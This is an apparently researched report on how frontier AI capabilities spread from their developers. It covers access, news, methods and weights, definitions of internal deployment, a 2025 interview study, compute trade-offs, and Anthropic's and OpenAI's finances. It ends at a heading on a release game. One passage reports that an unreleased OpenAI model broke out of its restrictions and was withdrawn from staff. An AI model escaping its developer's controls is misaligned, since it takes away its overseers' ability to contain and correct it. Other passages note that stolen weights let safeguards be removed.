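# How frontier AI capabilities spread beyond their developer: commercial pressure, leaks and public boasting

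## What can spread from a frontier developer, and what researchers expect

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models and also use them internally, increasingly to write code, prepare training data, and run and analyse experiments for the next model. Once a developer has a model that noticeably speeds up this research, it has to decide who else may use it.

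A frontier developer can release a model publicly to any paying or free user, restrict it to chosen customers, partners or government bodies, or keep it for its own staff. In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the argument for secrecy is that sole use of a system that accelerates research is an advantage worth guarding.

In practice these options overlap, because developers tend to use a model in-house before anyone else sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-attack skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A developer can also sell a weaker version and keep the full one in-house. So the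 questions are usually how long the strongest model stays in-house and how much of it is eventually released.

Diffusion is the spread, deliberate or not, of a capability or the means to reproduce it from one developer to others. Researchers interviewed in Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) named three pressures that promote diffusion: the commercial value of selling capabilities, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting. A milestone here is a capability that someone reaches for the first time, such as proving an open theorem or automating a research task.

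### Access, news, methods and weights

A capability can spread from its developer in at least four ways, which help a rival very differently. The rival might get access to the model, news that a milestone has been reached, the methods used to reach it, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, is an old but convenient case because all four show up in it or in the models that followed. Ben Cottier reconstructed the history in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Many of his estimates have wide error bars, and Cottier warns that some span a factor of ten, so the figures below are rough.

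**Access** lets a rival use the model without learning how it works. The rival can build products on it, test its abilities, get help with research, and perhaps train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model and receive text back. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words this way would cost about $4,000 and require almost no expertise. But the developer still runs the model, so it can monitor, limit or end the rival's access.

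**News** is knowledge only that something has been done, which a rival can use to decide where to spend its money. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) and free software tools. Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories under one parent company, already had the engineers, data and hardware, but had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper came out. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's publications, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make the discovery, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

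There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, OpenAI had published papers with measurements, so its rivals learned a good deal about its methods as well as the news itself. They would presumably have learned less from a one-line boast. Second, news is useful mainly to those who can act on it. Everyone in the field could read about GPT-3, yet Cottier was 85% confident that for two years the only publicly known models of its kind came from companies with machine-learning research operations and more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or state bodies.

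**Methods** save a rival from repeating the developer's trial and error. When EleutherAI, an independent research collective, built GPT-NeoX-20B, it copied the training settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, which Cottier estimated saved about a month. He also estimated that a full list of such settings saves a would-be replicator about 8% of the compute cost, which is useful but not decisive. A research insight can save far more. DeepMind's later work on how to balance model size against the amount of training data cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to roughly a third. Cottier also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which smaller models, datasets, software and implementation details spread separately and together make the big model easier to reproduce, even while its owner keeps it closed.

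Anyone who holds a model's **weights** can run it without the developer's permission, retrain it, or remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way of taking the weights back. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights closed. In May 2022, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3. Soon afterward, a research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people then had the skill and money to run such a model on their own equipment. Generating 150 million words with a private copy of BLOOM would cost about $240 in computing, although setting it up might take a very good computer science graduate three months.

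Keeping a model for internal use shuts off outside access but does much less to stop the spread of news, methods and weights. Staff can talk about a milestone or take a method to a new employer. Thieves can target the weights whether or not the model is on sale, and AI Frontiers lists theft of internal models as one of the two main threats from hidden development. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because, as of 2022, they did not seem to have played a part, so his evidence is almost entirely about what developers chose to publish.

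### What counts as internal deployment

Authors use the term "internal deployment" for two different things, and the difference affects what one would count.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, define a system as internally deployed when it is available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, but they also require the system to be working and producing something of value for the company, which excludes tools still under construction.

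*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) defines an internally deployed model by what it does inside the company. The model must perform privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the core systems that everything else runs on. The definition drops the word "exclusively", so a model can qualify even if customers are using it at the same time.

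AI companies use some of the coding assistants they sell for their own internal work. OpenAI sells Codex, and its research team has also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic sells Claude Code and can give it access to the company's own codebase; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote around 90% of the company's internal code. If "internal deployment" covered only models used exclusively inside the company, none of this would count, and a model would drop out of the category on the day it went on sale even if it was still writing training code. That definition would poorly serve anyone who worries about a flawed model damaging its successors. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most purposes outsiders want to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls are in place, and that whether the model is also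 sold has little bearing on either.

The proposers of the wider definition accept that it blurs the distinction between models that outsiders can use and models that they can't. When outsiders can't use a model, they can't easily find out how capable it is or how much harm a thief could do with it. The proposers suggest a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use.

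Anyone studying diffusion needs both ideas. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its own developer for real work, whether or not outsiders can also use it, and it bears on how fast the developer's own research moves. An unreleased model is one that nobody outside the developer can use, and that bears on what rivals can get hold of. Mythos Preview was both during its six weeks or more of unannounced use at Anthropic. A restricted release ends a model's unreleased status, strictly speaking, even when only a handful of partners have it. (Here the term is a little narrower than in the April 2026 proposal, with its "almost only".)

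The two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, also distinguish between releasing a model outside the company and using it internally. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, and must then publish a transparency report. Under separate provisions on internal use, large developers must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks and review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute defines "extensively". A developer that doesn't release a model can therefore withhold much of the information about it too, at least until something goes wrong and it has to file an incident report.

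### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

Severin Field interviewed people who build or study these systems and asked them about release. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

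The protocol had 14 core questions. In one, the interviewer asked people to suppose that AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, then asked whether organisations would deploy those systems or keep them internal, and what they would use them for. Software transcribed the recordings. The interviewer removed identifying details, read the transcripts and developed categories from the arguments people made, a method called inductive coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped classify each person's overall position. It received the anonymised transcripts one at a time, in separate sessions, with instructions to extract the relevant quotations and assign one of four labels: expects internal deployment, expects public deployment, uncertain or conditional, or no clear position.

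Twenty of the 25 gave answers clear enough to classify. Ten expected developers to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six said it would depend on the company, with Meta's open culture at one end and OpenAI's more closed approach at the other. In another kind of mixed answer, developers would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one that they never release. One interviewee whom Field quotes said that releasing the stronger model would be "not economical" and that it "risks distillation" by others.

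The abstract of the resulting paper reports that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. This is probably consistent with only half of those with a clear view expecting developers simply to keep such models, because the abstract's statement is broader. Someone in the mixed group, who thinks that developers will sell a cut-down model and keep the full one, can also agree that the best systems are increasingly out of public reach. The ten who expected developers to keep the models and the six in the mixed group add up to 16, so at least one more person must have come from the five without a clear position or the four who expected public release. Field likewise recounted in August 2026 that only four of 20 foresaw a publicly available product, while most expected AI systems to be increasingly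 hidden.

Interviewees also used "internal" fairly broadly. They generally meant that the public and commercial customers would not get the model, but they did not necessarily rule out access for government agencies, so some of what they had in mind would count as restricted release.

The reasons behind the forecasts are more informative than the split. The table shows how many of the 25 transcripts included each argument.

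| Direction | Argument | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | Compute is limited, and serving customers takes it from research | 10 |
| Keep internal | Security, and preventing the capability from spreading | 6 |
| Release | Developers need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Release | Governments will step in | 7 |
| Release | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
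| Release | Customers can find specialised uses that the developer cannot | 4 |
| Release | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

These counts show how many transcripts mentioned each factor, not how many interviewees expected it to decide the outcome. Financial pressure came up in ten transcripts, but only four people expected public release. So at least six interviewees mentioned the pressure to sell but thought something else would outweigh it, gave a mixed answer, or never settled on one. Similarly, competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts, but only ten people expected internal use, so at least two mentioned it without expecting that outcome.

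Some of the arguments grouped under release are about what governments might do or whether secrets would last, rather than a developer's choice to release anything. Those who expected governments to act talked about transparency rules, evaluations and mandatory access for agencies, and one frontier researcher thought that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Most of these measures would let officials see the model or get a copy of it without putting it on sale. Government action could also limit access, which Field reports that interviewees worried about. The three who doubted that secrets would last pointed to staff changing employers, espionage and rivals making the same discovery independently. Methods and news could spread in these ways while access to the model remained closed.

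A developer knows a great deal about AI but not much about most other industries, so for specialised uses it may gain more by trading with companies that know those industries than by trying to automate everything itself. Its business model also matters, because a company that depends on API sales has less freedom to withhold its best model than a laboratory inside a large technology firm with other income.

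The study's sample is small and not random. The project recruited partly through personal networks, and about six in seven of those invited did not take part. People who agree to an interview about AI automating its own development may well take the prospect more seriously than those who decline. Each interviewee accounts for five percentage points of the headline split. If two people moved from "internal" to "mixed", the split would be eight, eight and four, with no plurality for secrecy. The interviewer built the categories and applied them alone, so there was no second reader to measure agreement against, and the three-way split rests in part on a language model's judgement of what people meant. The study is a good catalogue of the considerations researchers had in mind in 2025 but only a rough measurement of their opinions, and what developers actually did in 2026 is better evidence about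 developers.

The interview study offers the least evidence on two of the pressures that push capabilities outward, leaks of milestones and the culture of boasting. Commercial pressure comes up in ten transcripts, but the results give no count for either of these. The three transcripts about secrets only partly overlap with leaking, since they also cover spies and independent discovery, and no category in the table corresponds to boasting. The published results show only that at least one of the 25 interviewees thought each mattered.

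## Why a developer would keep its strongest model to itself

In Field's interviews, the two most common reasons for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would take compute away from research. A third reason, that the developer can use its best model to build products nobody else can make yet, has become more prominent since. A developer may also want the model to speed up its own research, but it can sell the model and use it for research at the same time, so this is a reason to withhold it only if selling it would harm the company in some way.

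### Compute that customers use up

The most obvious drawback of selling access to a model is that chips answering customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time. Anthropic described how it handles this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has had more demand from customers than it could serve.

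Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C, for the next few months. It uses x of this to serve customers and the remaining C − x for research. Let S(x) be its income from sales after all costs other than compute, and let V(C − x) be what the research is worth to the company in dollars. The developer gets the largest total when the last unit of compute is worth the same in both uses:

S′(x) = V′(C − x)

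The prime mark means "the extra value from one more unit". If one more unit is worth $6 in research and $4 with a customer, the developer gains $2 by moving it to research. The gain shrinks with each unit moved. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so the next unit adds less value, and the developer drops its lowest-paying customers first, so the next unit gives up more revenue. The developer stops moving units when one more would be worth the same in either use.

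The company can also use sales income to buy compute later, which this version leaves out. Let m be the value to the company today of one dollar of sales income. If investors will fund anything worthwhile, m is close to 1, because the company could have raised that dollar anyway. If investors are reluctant, m is higher, and the condition becomes m × S′(x) = V′(C − x). If m is 1.5, the company should move compute that earns $4 from a customer to research only if it would be worth more than $6 there.

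A developer that follows this rule will almost always sell something. It would sell nothing only if its least useful hour of research compute were worth more to it than any customer would pay for an hour. A developer short of compute therefore has reason to raise prices or limit usage, but little reason to keep a model off the market altogether.

Only a different kind of cost can explain a decision to sell nothing: a cost of exposure, D, that arrives with the first few customers and grows little with further sales. If rivals learn from a model or use it for their own research, a small number of accounts may cause most of the damage. The developer can also sell an older model and keep the new one, so it should release the new one only if the extra income, beyond what the older model would earn, exceeds D. That extra income may be much smaller than total sales, so a fairly modest D could be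 enough for the developer to keep its newest model to itself.

### A worked example: ten to one against 1.8 to one

One of Field's interviewees valued $100,000 of compute at $1,000,000 of researcher salary, or $10 of research labour per dollar of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $1.80 of revenue per dollar spent. On these figures, compute returns more than five times as much in research as in sales, so a developer should keep moving compute from sales to research until the return on research falls to the return on sales.

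However, $1.80 is the wrong figure for the sales side, because dividing revenue by the whole compute bill counts research as a cost of serving customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that the bill covers training models as well as running them for customers. Tom's Hardware separated the two as far as the prospectus allowed, and the last two rows of this table come from dividing its figures.

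| Anthropic's accounts | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Whole compute bill | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Part spent on paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Part spent on research, training and staff use (estimated minimum) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving | $1.14 | $6.84 |

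So a dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. Subtracting them, and counting free use of Claude as a cost of finding customers, leaves about $4.40. Ten dollars is still more than either figure, but the gap has shrunk from more than fivefold to roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times.

These figures are averages, but the rule applies to the last unit of compute. The difference may not matter much for sales, because a company with more demand than it can serve could probably have sold another hour of compute at about the going price.

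It matters much more on the research side. If every doubling of research compute adds the same amount of value, the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to spending. A last research dollar worth ten dollars when Anthropic was spending $1.2 billion per half-year would then be worth only about two at $5.9 billion, which is less than the company was getting from customers. Nobody outside the company knows how the value actually changes with spending, and better models may have made research compute more productive in the meantime, so this only shows how sensitive the answer is.

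The interviewee's ten dollars also measures salary, which is not the same as value. A developer might use $100,000 of compute on work that it would never have paid people $1,000,000 to do, in which case the work is worth less than the salary. Or the researchers it needs may be unavailable at any price, in which case the work could be worth more. The ratio was also one person's estimate from 2025. I would not put any weight on the exact figure, but judging by how developers spend, ten to one is not absurdly far from what they seem to believe.

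Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. A year earlier, at most 44% went to serving customers.

 

Over the same year, the revenue from each dollar spent on serving rose sixfold. A developer that followed the rule and valued research as much as before would have shifted its compute split towards customers. Anthropic's split shifted towards research, which suggests that it came to value research even more highly. The split may also partly reflect old plans, since the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, demand grew 14-fold in a year, and it does not disclose how it divides its compute.

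The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research competes with model development for the same compute. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety work.

### How much developers already use their models for research

A model can be worth more to its developer than to any customer, because the developer can give it more access. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may receive the company's private code, permission to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems, which an outside user would not get. Staff can use versions without the usual refusals. The developer can also keep changing an internal model, since no customer depends on its behavior staying the same.

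Both leading companies report heavy use of this kind. According to Anthropic's own index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

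OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had also raised the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. That share could still be small if it started out tiny.

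The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop" the company's core plan, meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A prospectus is partly a sales document, but a company also has legal reasons to be careful about what it says in one.

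The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

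METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that number is. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower. Its technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

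Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey did little to support the report's conclusion.

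Even if the staff were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals could mean only a twofold gain for the company. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of their job, and no faster at the other half, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Experiments also take time to run, no matter how quickly someone writes the code for them.

OpenAI temporarily withdrew an unreleased model from its own staff after the model broke out of its restrictions. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration". This is only one employee's remark, but it suggests that staff had come to rely on a model that no customer could use.

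### Denying rivals the same tool

If a model speeds up research, rivals who can buy it get some of the same benefit. If one developer works at s times the normal pace for T months while its rivals continue at the normal pace, it pulls ahead by (s − 1) × T months of normal progress. At METR's central estimate of twice the normal pace, six months of sole use would add six months to its lead. At 1.3 times the normal pace it would add less than two months, and at three times, a year.

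This overstates the benefit of secrecy, because rivals have models of their own and can buy the developer's previous one. The benefit depends on how much better the newest model is than the best one rivals can already use, so a large improvement is worth keeping secret but a small one probably isn't. If the newest model would double the pace of research and the one on sale would multiply it by 1.8, withholding the newest for six months would gain the developer only a little over one month's worth of unaided research.

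Buying access also gives a rival less than the developer has. The rival gets the model with its refusals and usage limits, pays for each use, and leaves the developer a record of that use. But it can still connect the model to its own code and experiments, and may be able to train its models on the answers.

Anthropic's handling of METR's report shows which kinds of information it thinks would help competitors most. The company was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid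 Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

Both reasons support the same decision, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Anthropic was selling powerful models the whole time it hid the explanation of its speed, so it apparently thinks its methods would help rivals more than access to most of its models would.

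Anthropic did have stronger models that it was not selling. METR described three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. That doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld them to hold back rivals, because developers need time to test a model and prepare it for customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published. For at least the first few months, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is preparing a model for release or keeping it to itself.

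### Products that rivals cannot build

A developer might also keep a model because it can earn more by using it than by selling it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) argued that this depends on how far ahead the developer is. A developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. When several developers are tied, competition pushes down the price of access, and the profit comes from products built on top of the models. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build software that competitors can't build with older models. The newsletter placed OpenAI and Anthropic in this last group.

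A short lead reduces what a developer can charge for access to its strongest model, but it also reduces the time the developer has to build something with the model and win customers. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimates that open-source competitors need six to 12 months to catch up. After that, rivals can build similar products with their own models. Keeping the model private is therefore profitable only if customers stay, perhaps because they have moved their data and working habits into the product. This works better for an accounting system than for a chatbot that people can easily replace.

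By mid-2026, the predicted fall in the value of access had not shown up in Anthropic's accounts either. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. This is an imperfect test because its revenue also includes products such as Claude Code, but a company with such a high margin has little immediate reason to stop selling. Big Technology conceded that withholding the best models would probably wipe out the developers' income from API sales, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

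Selling a product built on the model, instead of the model itself, also wouldn't keep the model entirely hidden, because customers would still see its output. But they would see less of it through a program that fills in tax returns than through an API that answers any question.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit* goes further and suggests that developers could run whole businesses themselves, with financial trading as its main example. A trader who spots a mispriced share makes money only until others spot it too. The essay claims that the total value of such an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If the edge is worth $100 million to one firm, it's worth $50 million in total to two, or $25 million each. The original owner could charge the second firm at most $25 million and would end up with $50 million instead of $100 million, so it should keep the edge to itself.

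The exact proportion is an assumption, but the direction is right for trading, though wrong for most other uses. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations does not make the same model less valuable to a shipping company. Anthropic would also have to capture nearly a quarter of the trading industry to replace its current sales. The essay puts the industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, and Anthropic's sales were running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. There is little evidence so far that developers are moving towards keeping their strongest models to themselves. The essay cites a rumour that SSI, an AI start-up, trades internally, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs.

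A simple objection to all of these plans is that the developer's customers are better placed to do their own work. The owner of a shopping centre could run every shop in it, but lets the units to other businesses because a clothes retailer knows more about selling clothes, and the owner can collect rent without learning 50 trades. Four of Field's interviewees made a similar point about the customers of AI developers. A hospital or a law firm already has the clients and the licences, and the developer can take a share of its earnings through the price of access. Replacing these customers would make sense only if the developer became much better than them at their own work, and it would have perhaps a year to do so before others had similar models.

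The comparison understates the case for selling in one respect, because a landlord can't use a unit while letting it, whereas a developer with enough compute can sell access to a model and keep using it. But unlike a clothes shop, which doesn't learn how to build shopping centres by renting space in one, an AI company that rents a rival's model may learn a good deal about how to build a better model.

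The case for renting out the model is weakest for AI research. The developer already knows the field as well as any customer, its advantage shrinks when others have the same model, and the most interested customers are its direct competitors. It could let other industries use the model and try to refuse rival developers, but it would first have to identify them among its customers.

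## The pressure to sell

A frontier developer has to order compute long before it knows how many customers it will have, and most of the contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the chips. The money comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers to spend more later. Both groups care a good deal about how capable the models on sale are.

### From compute contracts to customers

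In a September 2026 draft of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The Google contract sets a minimum: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A company that promised to spend $10 billion in a year but needed only $7 billion of compute would still owe the other $3 billion.

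Developers accept such terms because waiting is expensive too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, the company said these purchases were a primary cause of the quarter's $567 million operating loss.

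The company owes the same amount whether it uses the chips for customers or for research, but research might bring in money in two years, while suppliers must be paid now. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts the compute commitments falling due in the 12 months after 30 September at $69.8 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and four quarters like that would bring in about $68 billion. Without further growth, these commitments would therefore take all of Anthropic's revenue, leaving nothing for salaries. The bill then rises to an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

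Sales grew 47% in that quarter, so the position is not hopeless, but the plan depends on growth continuing. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes a substantial part of it to notes that lenders can convert into shares, because the notes gained value as the company did.

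Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumption-based sales, in which customers pay for what they use and can use less the next month. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Without long contracts, that spending can also fall quickly, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost.

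Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) reports that two customers supplied 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, which would be about $3.3 billion. That figure comes from reposted market commentary on a draft, so it deserves less trust than the filed accounts. The rest of the customer base is fairly broad, with about 250 customers each having brought in at least $10 million over the previous year and more than 11,900 at least $100,000. Some may be rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, so part of the revenue Anthropic needs could come from the customers it has most reason to refuse. The amended prospectus did not give a figure for this.

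Investors can cover a shortfall for a while. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. In November, it received about $79 billion from its stock-market listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet. If it stopped selling altogether, this money would cover its compute commitments for a little over two years, ignoring all other costs. Anthropic can therefore afford to hold back a particular model for months, but it could not go without customers for long.

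Some of its financing also has revenue conditions. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, the chip company, to cover lease payments on equipment. The standard interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*). The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount.

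### Why the compute totals disagree

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from just over $500 billion to about $807 billion. The people who calculated these totals used different versions of the prospectus and counted different things. Anthropic itself later gave a higher total.

The $518 billion total combines $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, over $20 billion for AMD and up to $84.5 billion for xAI. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deals on 90 days' notice, but the total includes them at their maximum value. Without xAI and AMD, the total is about $414 billion, the 80% that Anthropic was more or less bound to pay.

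By October, a newer draft put the commitments above $600 billion, with $150 billion more under negotiation. It included $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Fortune counted $542–567 billion in the public filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. On the day of that filing, MarketWatch calculated $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this sum mixes commitments with potential spending, and adds that Anthropic had redacted its own total.

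| Total | Document | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September draft | Six partners, with cancelable deals at their maximum |
| Over $600bn | October draft | Commitments so far, without $150bn under negotiation |
| $542–567bn | Prospectus of 26 October | $417bn of agreements plus $125–150bn of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $807bn | Prospectus of 26 October | Firm commitments and potential spending together |
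| $895.4bn | Amended prospectus of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

The last figure best shows what Anthropic has promised, but half of it falls after 2030. The $447.5 billion that Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030 is more useful for judging the pressure to sell over the next few years.

### What is known of OpenAI's finances

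OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come mainly from investor presentations and anonymous sources quoted in the press. It told investors on 10 November that third-quarter revenue had risen by around 50% to $10 billion, according to press reports collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The Information's source put the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) notes that the Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion.

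The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). This choice can greatly affect the total. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI blamed the gap on its partners' gross revenue.

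Everything known about OpenAI's plans comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances who say it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the same report said OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. The Wall Street Journal puts OpenAI's compute bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, which one person told the Journal was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter (Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026)).

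If these numbers are roughly right, it is much harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic to hold back a model it could sell. OpenAI would need to average more than double its November sales throughout 2027 to meet its target, and in early December it was still trying to close a funding round. Investors had already cut the round by $10 billion and lowered the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

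### A release game with two developers

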